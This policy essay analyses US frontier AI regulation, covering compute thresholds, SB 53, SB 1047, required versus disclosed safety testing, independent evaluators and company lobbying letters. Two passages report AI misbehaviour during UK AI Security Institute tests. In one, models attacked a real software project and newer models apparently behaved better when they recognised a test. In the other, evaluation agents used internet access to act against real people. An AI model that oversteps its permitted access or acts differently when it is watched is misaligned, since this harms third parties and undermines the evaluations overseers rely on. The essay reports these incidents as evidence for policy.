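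McCandlish said that Anthropic had described 10²⁶ as a starting point when it backed SB 53, and that it has recommended 10²⁵ since June 2026. He expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently. If so, Anthropic is asking to give up an exemption that less efficient rivals never had. This is better evidence of sincerity than support for a rule that mainly burdens competitors. It is not conclusive, because Anthropic cannot see its rivals' figures and a company that already publishes safety reports on its models would find the extra duties easy to meet. Legislators also spent the six months after June debating the thresholds without knowing how many Claude models fell below 10²⁶.

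### Whether compute can work as a first filter

Sara Hooker made the general case against thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), while leading a research lab at the AI developer Cohere. She argued that hard-coded thresholds will probably fail to reduce risk and that "the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and rapidly changing" (quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026).

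*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes several ways for a capable model to stay below a compute threshold. A developer can train a small model on the outputs of a larger one (distillation), or fine-tune an existing model with typically less than 1% of the compute of its original training. The developer can also let the model do more computing each time someone uses it, for example by generating many answers and picking the best. According to *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), this last method could make a model below a threshold as powerful as one above it. The gains have limits, since a GPT-4-level model could probably not make good use of 100,000 times more computing per answer. A threshold that included such computing would depend on how people used the model as well as how the developer trained it.

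Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, defend a narrower use of compute, which is to identify models that deserve a closer look. This could mean requiring the developer to notify the government and test the model. The test results, rather than the compute figure, would then inform which precautions are appropriate. They also want regulators to update the thresholds and combine them with other measures.

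Hooker therefore disagrees with Heim and Koessler less than their papers' titles suggest. Neither side's argument supports a permanent compute threshold that alone determines what a developer must do. They differ over whether compute is a good enough measure for deciding which models get tested. The efficiency data support Hooker's position if the threshold stays fixed, because nobody will run the follow-up tests on a dangerous model that falls below it.

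Setting the filter low would catch more of these models, but also more harmless ones. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) projects that 165 models will exceed 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028, and that 81 will exceed 10²⁶. These forecasts may be too high if other developers' training is as efficient as Anthropic's. The burden of covering 165 models would depend on what the filter triggers. If a notification costs $50,000 and a full audit costs $2 million (both invented figures), notifying the government about all 165 would cost about $8 million, while auditing them all would cost $330 million. A low threshold is therefore much easier to defend for notification than for audits.

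### Alternatives and whom they would cover

A capability trigger would apply a rule to any model that could do something specific, such as help a novice make a biological weapon. Capability is closer than compute to what lawmakers care about, and the trigger would cover a small developer with a dangerous model. But someone has to test a model before anyone knows whether the rule applies. If only the developer tests, it can avoid the rule by testing badly or not at all. A capability trigger therefore still needs a way to decide who must test, and compute is one of the few measures available before training.

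Kaplan reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed using pretraining loss as a measure between compute and capability. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, with lower values meaning better predictions. Companies would adopt common limits based partly on loss and commit not to pass each limit until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Loss reflects gains in efficiency that a compute count misses, but it does not measure what a model learns from reinforcement learning, when developers teach it to write code and solve science problems. Pachocki's plan is also voluntary, so a company that supports it might not accept a binding rule.

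Updatable thresholds would still be measured in compute, but an agency could change the number. SB 53 originally gave the Attorney General power to adjust which developers it covered. The legislature removed that power, one of several changes made "to address opposition concerns", according to a committee analysis from the California Assembly (2025). Instead, the California Department of Technology will send the legislature annual recommendations, starting in 2027. Orrick warns in *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) that nothing guarantees the thresholds will keep pace. If the legislature acts on the first recommendation a year later, the number will be more than two years old. At the sixfold rate, it would then be at least 36 times too high to cover the capabilities it covered at first.

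The amendment does not show which opponents wanted the Attorney General's power removed. A company that did would have little basis for complaining that the law's threshold is out of date. Anyone who asks for an updatable threshold should also say whether it should rise or fall. Tracking a fixed capability requires lowering it every year, while keeping the number of regulated models small requires raising it as developers use more compute.

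In a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a policy research organization, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed regulating companies instead of models. They suggested using a company's spending on AI research and development to decide whether a rule applies. Ball has since joined OpenAI (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, *Trust but Verify*, 2026).

The case for this approach has become stronger as single training runs have become a smaller part of what developers do. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) puts the company's computing and infrastructure bill at almost $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026. The illustrative $140 million training run would be less than 2% of that. Much of the remaining compute goes to serving customers, but some supports research that could produce dangerous models. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli,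 2026) uses a model in which software progress is proportional to (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45. On that assumption, halving a company's research compute would slow its progress by about 27%, even if every training run stayed below 10²⁶.

Size tests miss small developers, however. In *California SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature found that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in future. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, already had models below the law's compute threshold in 2025, though US government tests found them much easier to hijack than comparable American models, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). A test based only on revenue would also miss a laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and no product. The proposed *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act* tries to prevent this by considering valuation,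 capital raised, research spending, revenue, compute and staff, and has a separate capability requirement.

| Rule | Effect on the largest developers | Effect on smaller developers |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ operations per model | Misses models that they train efficiently | Exempts nearly all |
| 10²⁵ operations plus a size test, as Anthropic proposes | Covers many more of their models | Exempts those below the size test |
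| Capability trigger | Depends on who does the testing | Covers those with dangerous models |
| Updatable threshold | Depends on which way the number moves | Depends on which way the number moves |
| Company-based rule | Can cover research and internal use as well as releases | Exempts those below the size test |

A company-based rule would usually regulate the largest developers more than a 10²⁶ compute threshold would, and a capability trigger that they tested themselves could regulate them much less. A company that criticizes compute thresholds because they miss dangerous models should therefore accept a lower threshold or a company-based rule. If it objects that they catch harmless models, it could ask for lighter duties near the threshold, such as notification without an audit.

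## Evidence on required safety tests and on disclosure rules

After setting the threshold for which developers a law covers, legislators still have to decide how those developers must check their models for danger. They can name the tests, require testing that meets a stated goal, or require only that each developer publish what it does. Recent results support much of the companies' complaint about the first option, but they do not show that testing should be voluntary.

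### Rules and principles

Lawyers call a specific requirement a rule and a general one a principle. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of driving, where a ban on going faster than 70 miles per hour is a rule and a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a principle. Drivers know in advance whether they are breaking a speed limit, and a camera can prove it. Someone has to judge case by case whether a speed was reasonable, but that duty still makes sense in fog, when 70 miles per hour would be reckless.

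Requirements to test AI models can range from general to specific. The most general version that Schuett and colleagues consider would require developers to test their systems with adequate methods. A more specific one would list the types of capability to examine, involve independent third parties and require developers to take the results into account when deciding on release. The most specific would prescribe a detailed testing regime. A disclosure law can be equally precise about what a company must publish while still letting it do very little testing.

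| | Named tests | Testing to a stated goal | Disclosure only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Run test X, with setup Y, before each release | Show by adequate testing that the model cannot seriously help a novice build a biological weapon | Publish a testing plan and the results, and follow the plan |
| Who chooses the tests | The legislature or a regulator | The developer, but the regulator can reject them | The developer |
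| What breaks the law | Skipping the test | Inadequate testing | Not publishing, or departing from the plan |
| Main weakness | The tests age | "Adequate" is open to dispute | A weak plan is legal |

### The companies' case against named tests

Amodei's warning that a fixed list could waste most of the compliance effort rests partly on how fast the technology changes. In *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (December 2025), Anthropic asked Congress for minimum standards that could adapt as best practices emerged, and opposed locking in specific technical approaches.

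Requiring specific tests can also discourage companies from thinking about risks for themselves. Schuett and colleagues warn that specific rules lead to a box-ticking attitude. If a company can be fined for skipping a listed test but not for ignoring an unlisted danger, its managers will tend to assign staff to the listed test first. An engineer who notices a new kind of failure then has to compete with legally required work for time to investigate it.

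The third worry is that legislators will choose the wrong test and be unable to get rid of it. Once a test is in a statute, evaluators sell it and compliance departments specialize in it, which gives them a stake in keeping it. A bad test can also spread to other states. Singer and colleagues note that California's SB 53 has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, which might well have copied a badly chosen test if SB 53 had included one.

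### How quickly tests have aged

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games whose rules players have to work out for themselves. People can solve all of them, but frontier models scored under 1% when the ARC Prize Foundation launched the benchmark in March 2026. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that by September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on an adapted one. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra then reached 100% on an adapted setup. These results show that a test can go from nearly impossible for models to nearly useless in the time a legislature might take to pass a bill, although nobody would use these puzzles to decide whether a model is safe to release.

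The gap between the two setups matters as much as the speed. The standard setup carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep, while the adapted setup preserves the model's reasoning between steps and compresses long conversations. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the effect of the same two changes on an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra scored 38.6% on the standard setup with medium reasoning effort and 99.9% on the adapted setup with high effort. If a law required extra safeguards for any model scoring above 50% on some test of dangerous skills, a difference like this could decide whether the safeguards applied. A law that names a test therefore also has to specify the setup, and the setup can go out of date too.

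Tests of hacking ability, which a safety law might require, have become outdated almost as quickly. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, spent five months building Zero Energy, a test range that simulates a company network. An earlier AISI range, which simulated a small, weakly defended network, was first completed by a model only in April. Zero Energy had stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke into it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

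The result is less dramatic because AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The test remained useful after the models had beaten it because it also measured the time and money they needed. A successful attack typically took GPT-6 Astra 42.6 hours and $429, and GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and $168. A law that required only a record of whether a model succeeded would have missed that improvement.

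AISI also tracks the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long human experts would need. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in November 2025 AISI estimated this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and newer models have since exceeded its projections. At 4.7 months per doubling, models would catch up in about 14 months with a test whose tasks are eight times too long for them today. A legislature that revised its tests every three years would need tasks about 200 times too long, and evaluators might have no practical way to build or check tasks that hard.

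Older public tests have done even worse. David Slater, co-founder of the security testing firm Armadin, said the firm's agents beat every public cyber benchmark within four weeks (Constantin, 2026, *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests*). Armadin has an interest in making this claim, but Stanford's 2026 AI Index also found that tests meant to last for years had become too easy within months.

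A better-designed test can stay useful for longer. The evaluation company Irregular grades its FrontierCyber challenges, which use real software and hardware, from Easy to Elite. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the success rate rose from 14% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% with GPT-6 Astra on Easy challenges, and from 17% to 39% on Hard ones, but neither model solved an Elite challenge. GPT-6 Astra would therefore have been classed as able to do the hardest thing on the list under a law that named Zero Energy, but not under one that named FrontierCyber.

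An outdated test can be too strict or too lenient, depending on what it measures. If success at an easy hacking task triggers extra duties, eventually every model will trigger them, including harmless ones. An outdated test of safeguards is too lenient, which is more dangerous. If it uses a fixed set of forbidden questions, a developer can train its model to refuse exactly those, and the model will pass even if it still answers reworded versions.

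Models can also notice that they are being tested. In July 2026, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project. AISI (October 2026), in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, replayed the scenario with newer Claude models, which attacked less often and more often said they were being tested. On its own, the lower attack rate could mean either that the newer models were safer or that they behaved better because they suspected a test. A published test that stays the same for years is probably easier to recognize, especially if copies of it end up in training data. But models can recognize new tests too, so the problem affects every kind of testing requirement, not just those that name specific tests.

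### Updatable standards or no mandate

The evidence is strong enough that a legislature should not write particular tests into a statute, but it does not follow that developers should be free not to test. To justify that freedom, a company would have to argue that a testing requirement would not do more good than harm, however often a regulator revised it. The companies' own use of tests makes this hard to argue. Anthropic writes that its voluntary safety policy, which relies on capability tests, has informed its development and deployment decisions since 2023. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cyber capability, and AISI's tests supported the rating.

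The best argument for having no mandate is that required tests might displace better voluntary ones. For example, a developer might choose to have 50 people testing for catastrophic risks without any law. If a law with a fixed list of tests required 80 people, the developer might move those 50 onto the list and add 30 more. At first, nearly all of the listed work is useful, so the law adds about 30 people's worth of testing. If half the list becomes obsolete, only 40 people are doing useful work, fewer than there would be without the law. If 95% of the effort were wasted, as in Amodei's example, only four would be. But if a regulator keeps the list current, the number stays near 80, so the argument applies to lists that nobody updates.

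Schuett and colleagues suggest deciding separately how specific each requirement should be and who should fill in the details. A legislature could set the goal in a statute, and a regulator or standards body could then specify the tests and change them without a new law. Whoever specifies the tests needs expertise, a fast way to make changes and incentives that match the public's. They think even official guidance on testing should stay general for now, mainly because the best methods of elicitation differ between models and a developer's own staff usually know them best. Elicitation means drawing out everything a model can do by giving it tools, better instructions or extra training.

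The ARC-AGI-3 results support this, since OpenAI found settings that tripled its model's score on someone else's test. OpenAI had good reason to look for them, because a high score on a reasoning test is good publicity. On a test of whether a model can help build weapons, a high score might delay the release, so a developer would have less reason to look for better settings or disclose them, even if it is the best at finding them.

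Schuett and colleagues recognize that developers' incentives differ from the public interest. They want regulators and third parties to closely oversee how companies apply the general principles, and they want governments to build expertise urgently. They also think reporting duties should already be quite specific, because it is fairly clear what governments need to know and companies have reasons to withhold information. They expect regulation to rely more on rules over time. A company cannot fairly cite their work in support of a vague duty to test unless it also accepts the oversight they call for.

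Their recommendations rest on stated assumptions, including that regulators know too little to write detailed rules but enough to judge whether a company's practices are adequate. Zero Energy suggests that the first part of this assumption is becoming less true for hacking, at least in Britain, where a government body built a demanding test with help from the security firm SpecterOps. That strengthens the case for more specific cyber requirements than they favoured in 2024. It provides little evidence about loss of control, where evaluators agree less on what to measure.

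An updatable standard has its own drawbacks. A developer may not know, when it starts training, which test its model will face a year later. A regulator also gains power when it can change the requirements without a vote. Keeping the exact tests secret would make them harder to train against, but outsiders could not tell whether the tests were any good. In July, Constantin reported that US agencies had until August 1 to set up a classified process for benchmarking frontier models.

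### Why disclosure alone is not enough

SB 53 requires a company to follow the safety framework it publishes, but does not set standards for what the framework must contain, as the Carnegie Endowment explains. A company that changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and justify the change. Anthropic argues that these rules stop companies from quietly abandoning their commitments when competition increases.

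It also makes a vague plan the safest legally. Suppose one company promises 1,000 hours of expert testing on biological weapons and carries out 900, while another promises "appropriate" testing and carries out 50. The first company has broken its framework and risks a penalty, but the second has probably complied even though it tested its model far less. Public criticism might push the second company to do better, but a lawyer would advise the first to promise less next year.

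The other weakness is that outsiders have to take much of what they read on trust. Under SB 53, a large developer's transparency report must cover the results of its risk assessments and the involvement of third-party evaluators "if any", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). A developer could accurately report that testers found no dangerous capability, or the 38.6% score in the earlier example, without giving readers any way to know whether the testers looked hard enough.

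*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), whose recommendations influenced SB 53, called for a "trust but verify" approach. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) quotes the report's warning that transparency alone is insufficient, since tobacco companies distorted public understanding despite the available evidence. ARI fears that, without third-party verification, the state will enforce SB 53 only in fairly egregious cases.

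California's SB 1047 would have required annual independent audits, as Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* notes, and the California State Assembly described amendments that would have added third-party assessments to SB 53. As enacted, SB 53 requires neither audits nor red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave, according to Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026). Stanford Law School's *California’s Disclosure Gambit* (2026) contrasts this with nuclear power, where regulators rely on inspection and verification.

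Supporters of disclosure can reply that it was meant as a first step. Ball and Ramakrishnan argued in a 2025 Carnegie Endowment paper that regulation's main task for now was to reduce uncertainty about the risks. That was a reasonable case for starting with transparency, but it weakens as evidence about the risks accumulates. Amodei wrote in June 2026 that Anthropic had chosen transparency while the risks were unclear, and that "now the risks are clearly here".

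### Independent evaluators

Legislators can also put the goal in the law and have independent evaluators choose the tests. The tests can then change as fast as the evaluators can build them, and the public does not have to rely entirely on the developer's account. If evaluators check only whether a company followed its own framework, they can expose false claims but have to approve a weak plan that was carried out faithfully. They therefore also need the authority to find the plan itself inadequate.

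The simplest arrangement is for the developer to hire and pay its evaluators, as in the Massachusetts proposal. The best evidence on whether this makes them lenient comes from outside AI. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment in Gujarat, India, where polluting factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories cut their emissions.

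A levy on frontier developers could fund AI evaluators in a similar way. It would also let developers share the cost of building a test instead of each paying for its own. Sharing would help because a test can take far more to build than to run. The Zero Energy range took five months to build, while a typical successful run on it cost a few hundred dollars in model usage. Random assignment would be harder to copy, since few organizations can test for both hacking and biological weapons, and methods for measuring pollution are much better established than methods for measuring what a model can do.

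Someone also has to decide who qualifies as an evaluator. Under a self-certification scheme like the one in Anthropic's leaked draft, a developer could look for the most lenient evaluator. Amodei's essay proposes either a government agency or private organizations that the government authorizes and inspects, but doesn't specify who would pay them. Inspection works best if the government repeats some of the tests. If it rechecked one evaluation in five at random, an evaluator that falsified five would have about a 67% chance of being caught at least once, provided the rechecks were reliable. The government would need its own skilled testers to do this.

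Even an honest, well-paid evaluator can miss a danger if it has too little access. The evaluator needs a version of the model without safeguards, and the settings and tools that get the best performance from it, to find out what the model can do. It also has to attack the version that customers will use, to check whether the public is protected. Developers could reasonably worry about trade secrets, but confidentiality rules can deal with most of that. A legal duty to hand over the best known settings would help evaluators see the model's full capabilities, if there were a penalty for holding them back.

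Evaluators also need time. Constantin reports that AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13 and published its results about two weeks after the launch. Four days may be enough for a test on a simulated network that a model can beat in 15 hours. Studies of whether a model helps novices in a laboratory take far longer. For these studies to affect a release, a law would have to delay the release or let evaluators start on earlier versions of the model.

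Access also creates risks. During the July test, AISI's agents used their internet connection to act against real people, and AISI paused its most dangerous cyber evaluations. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the changes AISI made before resuming most of its work around October 1, including tighter control of internet access and live monitoring. Private evaluators would need comparable security, which smaller ones may struggle to afford. If the law had required every release to wait for AISI, the pause could have delayed them all, and if it had let releases go ahead, some models might have been released without the paused evaluations. Licensing several evaluators would make either outcome less likely.

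## The letters on California's SB 1047 and what the amendments changed

California came close to requiring independent audits in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047, State Senator Scott Wiener's bill on catastrophic risk from the largest models. The companies' responses to the bill are unusually good evidence about their motives. They put their objections in writing, and legislators amended the bill in August to address some of them. Each company then had to decide what to say while Governor Gavin Newsom could still veto the bill.

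### The bill before August

In June 2024, the bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million of computing power. The most advanced models of the time used about a tenth as much compute, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024), so the bill would not initially have covered any existing model.

Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to write a safety and security protocol giving "reasonable assurance" against critical harms. These included mass casualties from a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon, and at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or from a model acting on its own. The developer would also have had to be able to shut the model down, and could not have released it if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.

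From 2028, the developer would have needed a certificate from an accredited auditor before releasing a model. This requirement would have been much like needing a licence, although the committee said the bill did not create a "state-sponsored licensing regime". A new state body, the Frontier Model Division, would have accredited the auditors and, from 2027, adjusted the compute threshold. The Attorney General could have sought penalties before any harm occurred, of up to 10% of the model's development cost (excluding labour) for a first violation and 30% for later ones.

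Business groups had already found real faults in the text, and correcting them improved it. An earlier version exempted developers that could show, before training, that a model would have no hazardous capabilities. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, called this a "perpetual catch-22" because nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. The committee agreed and removed the exemption, so every covered developer would have to write a protocol. After the Chamber complained that the shutdown duty would impede open release, the committee also limited that duty to models under the developer's control.

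### What Anthropic asked for in July

Anthropic (2024) wrote on July 23 to Buffy Wicks, chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee, that it did not support the bill "in its current form". It agreed that companies lack adequate incentives to manage catastrophic risks without regulation. Its main objection was to pre-harm enforcement, because the state would be judging protocols in a field with no established best practices and might be wrong about what works. As evidence, Anthropic said that its leaders had spent months drafting a voluntary safety policy and still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product launch.

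Anthropic proposed an approach it called deterrence, in which each developer would have to publish a protocol but could decide what went into it. Before a catastrophe, the state could act only if a developer failed to write, publish or follow its protocol, made materially false statements about it, or created an imminent catastrophic risk. After a catastrophe, a developer would share liability if its protocol fell short of best practice in a way that materially contributed to the harm, even if someone else had misused the model.

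Anthropic was accepting some liability for downstream misuse, under a standard close to reasonable care, which put it at odds with much of the industry. In June, the startup investor Y Combinator and more than 100 startups had argued in a letter that responsibility should lie with the people who abuse AI models, not with those who create them. Anthropic answered this kind of argument by saying that a laptop manufacturer cannot realistically stop a terrorist from using its product, but an AI developer can train a model to refuse.

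The letter contained 15 requests, six of which Anthropic treated as major. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), as passed at the end of August, shows how lawmakers responded to them.

| Anthropic's request | The final bill | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Make the quality of the protocol a factor in judging reasonable care | One of four listed factors | Granted |
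| Remove rules on uniform pricing | No pricing rules | Granted |
| Remove references to perjury and criminal penalties | No new criminal liability | Granted |
| Allow outside testing before the developer's own assessment | Allows use for "reasonable evaluation" first | Granted |
| Stop naming deletion of a model as a remedy | Does not name it, though courts keep broad powers | Largely granted |
| Publish a redacted protocol instead of filing it with the new agency | Developer publishes it; the Attorney General can see the full version | Largely granted |
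| Narrow pre-harm enforcement | Penalties only after harm or an imminent threat; court orders at any time | Partly granted |
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | No division, but an existing agency takes over its main tasks | Partly granted |
| Expect less precise and reproducible test plans | Developer records tests before release, not before training | Partly granted |
| Count a retrained model as new only above $10 million or 10% of the original cost, whichever is greater | $10 million and 3 × 10²⁵ operations | Partly granted |
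| Drop whistleblower duties for contractors | Contractors can use the developer's reporting process | Partly granted |
| Remove customer checks by cloud providers | Still there | Refused |
| Limit whistleblower protection to matters involving the protocol | Still broader | Refused |
| Exclude authorized military uses and drop the catch-all category of critical harm | No general military exclusion; catch-all still there | Refused |
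| Allow 15 days to report an incident, instead of 72 hours | Still 72 hours | Refused |

Some of these classifications are debatable, and the letter was not the only cause of the changes. By July 3, the California Legislature had amended the bill eight times, and many other groups were lobbying. By then, the press was describing OpenAI as "the latest AI developer to voice opposition" in a long campaign against the bill.

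Fortune (2024) used those words on August 26 and reported that Wiener had amended the bill in response to the industry's criticism but had not conceded every point.

In one respect, legislators were more lenient than Anthropic had asked. Anthropic's plan would have let the state act against a company that never published a protocol or did not follow it, but under the final bill such a company would have faced no civil penalty until its violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. Until then, the state could have sought "only injunctive relief", meaning a court order to comply, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047*.

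The request about retrained models counts against the view that Anthropic was only protecting itself. If another company spent $50 million retraining a $1 billion Anthropic model, that company could become the responsible developer under the final bill. Under Anthropic's wording, it would have had to spend $100 million first, so Anthropic would have remained responsible.

### What changed in August

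The Appropriations Committee passed the bill 11 to 3 on August 15, and legislators amended it on August 19 and 22, according to LegiPlex. Nathan Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* explains the main changes from the perspective of a sponsor, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund.

The amendments replaced the duty to give "reasonable assurance" with a duty to take reasonable care. The Government Operations Agency took over three of the abolished division's tasks: updating the compute threshold, issuing safety guidance and writing binding rules for auditors. The board overseeing this work grew from five members to nine. Anyone who spent less than $10 million retraining a covered model would have no duties as a developer.

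The amendments also removed the requirement that a developer have a certificate before releasing a model. Instead, an independent auditor would check compliance every year starting in 2026, two years earlier than in the June version of the bill. The developer would have to publish a redacted report but would not have to follow the auditor's recommendations.

The new wording on retrained models seems to contain a serious mistake. Read literally, it counts a retrained copy as a "covered model derivative" only if the retraining cost more than $10 million. A model cheaply retrained to remove its safeguards would then fall outside the definition, even though the bill's duties on misuse depend heavily on that definition. A court might have read the clause more sensibly. Anthropic, OpenAI and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce did not mention the problem in their August letters, though they may have written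 them before the wording appeared.

### Anthropic's second letter

On August 21, Dario Amodei wrote to Newsom that the amended bill was "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill", which is fair given the table above. Anthropic (2024) judged that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but said it was not certain of this and did not ask Newsom to sign.

Amodei's main remaining worry was that the audits might bring back enforcement before any harm had occurred. Auditors would have to check compliance with the whole bill, including the vague duty of reasonable care, under rules written by a state agency. He was responding to legislators, who had just made those rules binding. His worry had some basis, since the first audits were due in 2026 but the agency had until January 2027 to issue the rules. Amodei also disliked the Attorney General's power to seek court orders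 before any harm. Calvin answered that California courts grant such orders only where there is a threat of irreparable injury.

Legislators had refused to act on the other complaints, which concerned customer checks by cloud providers, the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and the scope of whistleblower protection. Amodei thought these burdens would probably be manageable if the state used its powers carefully.

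Amodei also wrote in the letter that any law on frontier AI should do more than require companies to publish safety plans, because a company could declare a very weak plan and face only public disapproval. Anthropic wanted stronger incentives as well, such as liability or private regulators. Amodei expected serious misuse to become possible within perhaps one to three years, and doubted that Congress would act in time.

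### OpenAI's letter and Wiener's reply

OpenAI wrote to Wiener the same day to oppose the bill. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, argued that biological, chemical and nuclear risks are matters of national security, which federal agencies have the expertise to handle. OpenAI (2024) also warned that states would compete with the federal government for scarce experts, and that the bill could slow innovation and drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California.

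Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). This is nearly right. Kwon objected to having state bodies enforce safety protocols, but not to anything a developer would have to do under those protocols. Wiener also said that OpenAI had acknowledged the core provisions as "reasonable and implementable", which was an overstatement because Kwon's letter supported only the intent behind some provisions.

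The argument for federal regulation has some merit, because the US government knows more than California about biological weapons and a developer would rather deal with one regulator than fifty. But the bill already stated that it would not apply where federal law preempted it, and it required the state's guidance to be consistent with that of federal standards bodies. The disagreement was therefore about what should happen until Congress acted.

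Kwon pointed to three federal bills that OpenAI had endorsed. According to his letter, one would give congressional backing to the US AI Safety Institute, another would widen access to research resources, and the third would fund AI education. Kwon also cited voluntary commitments to the White House. None of this would have required a frontier developer to do anything about catastrophic risk. Wiener agreed that Congress should ideally deal with the problem but doubted that it would. More than two years later, Congress has not passed a law on frontier AI safety.

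### The Chamber of Commerce and Elon Musk

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), which is separate from the California Chamber, asked Newsom on August 22 to veto the bill if it passed as drafted. It said the requirements were premature, would duplicate federal efforts and could deter small businesses from building on open-source models.

Legislators had largely met the most direct version of that last objection, because a small business that spent under $10 million on retraining a model would have had no duties as a developer. The bill could still have affected small businesses indirectly if large developers worried about liability stopped publishing their models, leaving fewer to build on. The Chamber did not distinguish between the direct and indirect effects or ask for any particular amendment. It also pointed out that nearly a third of small businesses in California already used AI, but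 the bill put no duties on businesses that only used it.

Not every frontier developer's leader was opposed. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, posted on August 26 that California should probably pass the bill.

### How the companies do on the tests

| | Main objection | What legislators changed | Position afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Penalties before harm, and a new agency with vague powers | Narrowed the penalties and abolished the agency, but moved some of its powers elsewhere | Cautiously favourable, without an endorsement |
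| OpenAI | Frontier AI is a federal matter | Nothing that would answer this, since only withdrawing the bill could | Opposed |
| U.S. Chamber of Commerce | Premature, duplicates federal work, harms open source | Removed developer duties for cheap retraining | Opposed |

Among the companies, Anthropic responded most constructively to SB 1047. It identified the provisions it objected to, proposed a binding alternative, and viewed the bill more favourably after legislators adopted about half of the changes it wanted. Newsom could still veto the bill at that point, so Anthropic was not just accepting a law it could no longer stop.

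Anthropic's letters would be stronger evidence if the company had made firmer commitments. In July it promised support only if legislators made every change it requested, and said that it "may or may not" support the bill if they made only some. That left it free to take either position later, and it used much of that freedom in its August letter. The amended bill would also have cost Anthropic fairly little, since it already had a safety policy of the kind the bill required. Sharing liability for misuse was the part most likely to be expensive.

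Anthropic's later actions fit its 2024 argument reasonably well. Amodei wrote that August that more prescriptive rules might make sense in as little as two to three years, once best practices were better established. In June 2026, 22 months later, the company proposed mandatory testing and a government power to block releases. If Anthropic had been using the immaturity of the science as an excuse, it could easily have kept doing so. But in September 2025 it also backed SB 53, which still permits the weak plans Amodei had warned about. According to KQED, it was the first large AI company to back the bill.

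Anthropic also changed its position on the compute threshold. In July 2024, it wanted the state to be able to raise the 10²⁶ threshold but not lower it. By June 2026, it was recommending 10²⁵. Faster gains in training efficiency are a good reason to change, but the earlier request would have made the law go out of date even sooner.

OpenAI's letter gives much less reason to think that the company objected only to the bill's design. Its staff had discussed the bill with Wiener's for months, yet Kwon suggested no amendments. OpenAI had preferred federal regulation since at least 2023, when Altman asked Congress for licensing. But in 2026 it supported Illinois's SB 3444, which would have limited liability for harm from the same kinds of weapons that OpenAI had called a federal matter. OpenAI could answer that the Illinois bill let developers choose an agreement with a federal agency. Even so,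 it was evidently willing to let a state legislate on these risks when the law would reduce its liability.

None of this shows that OpenAI would have opposed every binding rule. Its letter is consistent with a sincere belief in federal regulation, and also with a wish to avoid regulation for as long as possible. Wiener could have learned more by asking whether OpenAI would accept the same duties in a federal law, or in a state law that expired when Congress passed its own.

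### Whether Anthropic weakened the bill

The less charitable reading is that Anthropic used its reputation for safety to remove the bill's most useful provisions. It asked legislators to drop the specialist agency, let companies choose the content of their protocols, give them five times as long to report incidents, and protect fewer whistleblowers. Above all, it wanted the state to rely mainly on liability after a catastrophe, when the company responsible might be unable to pay.

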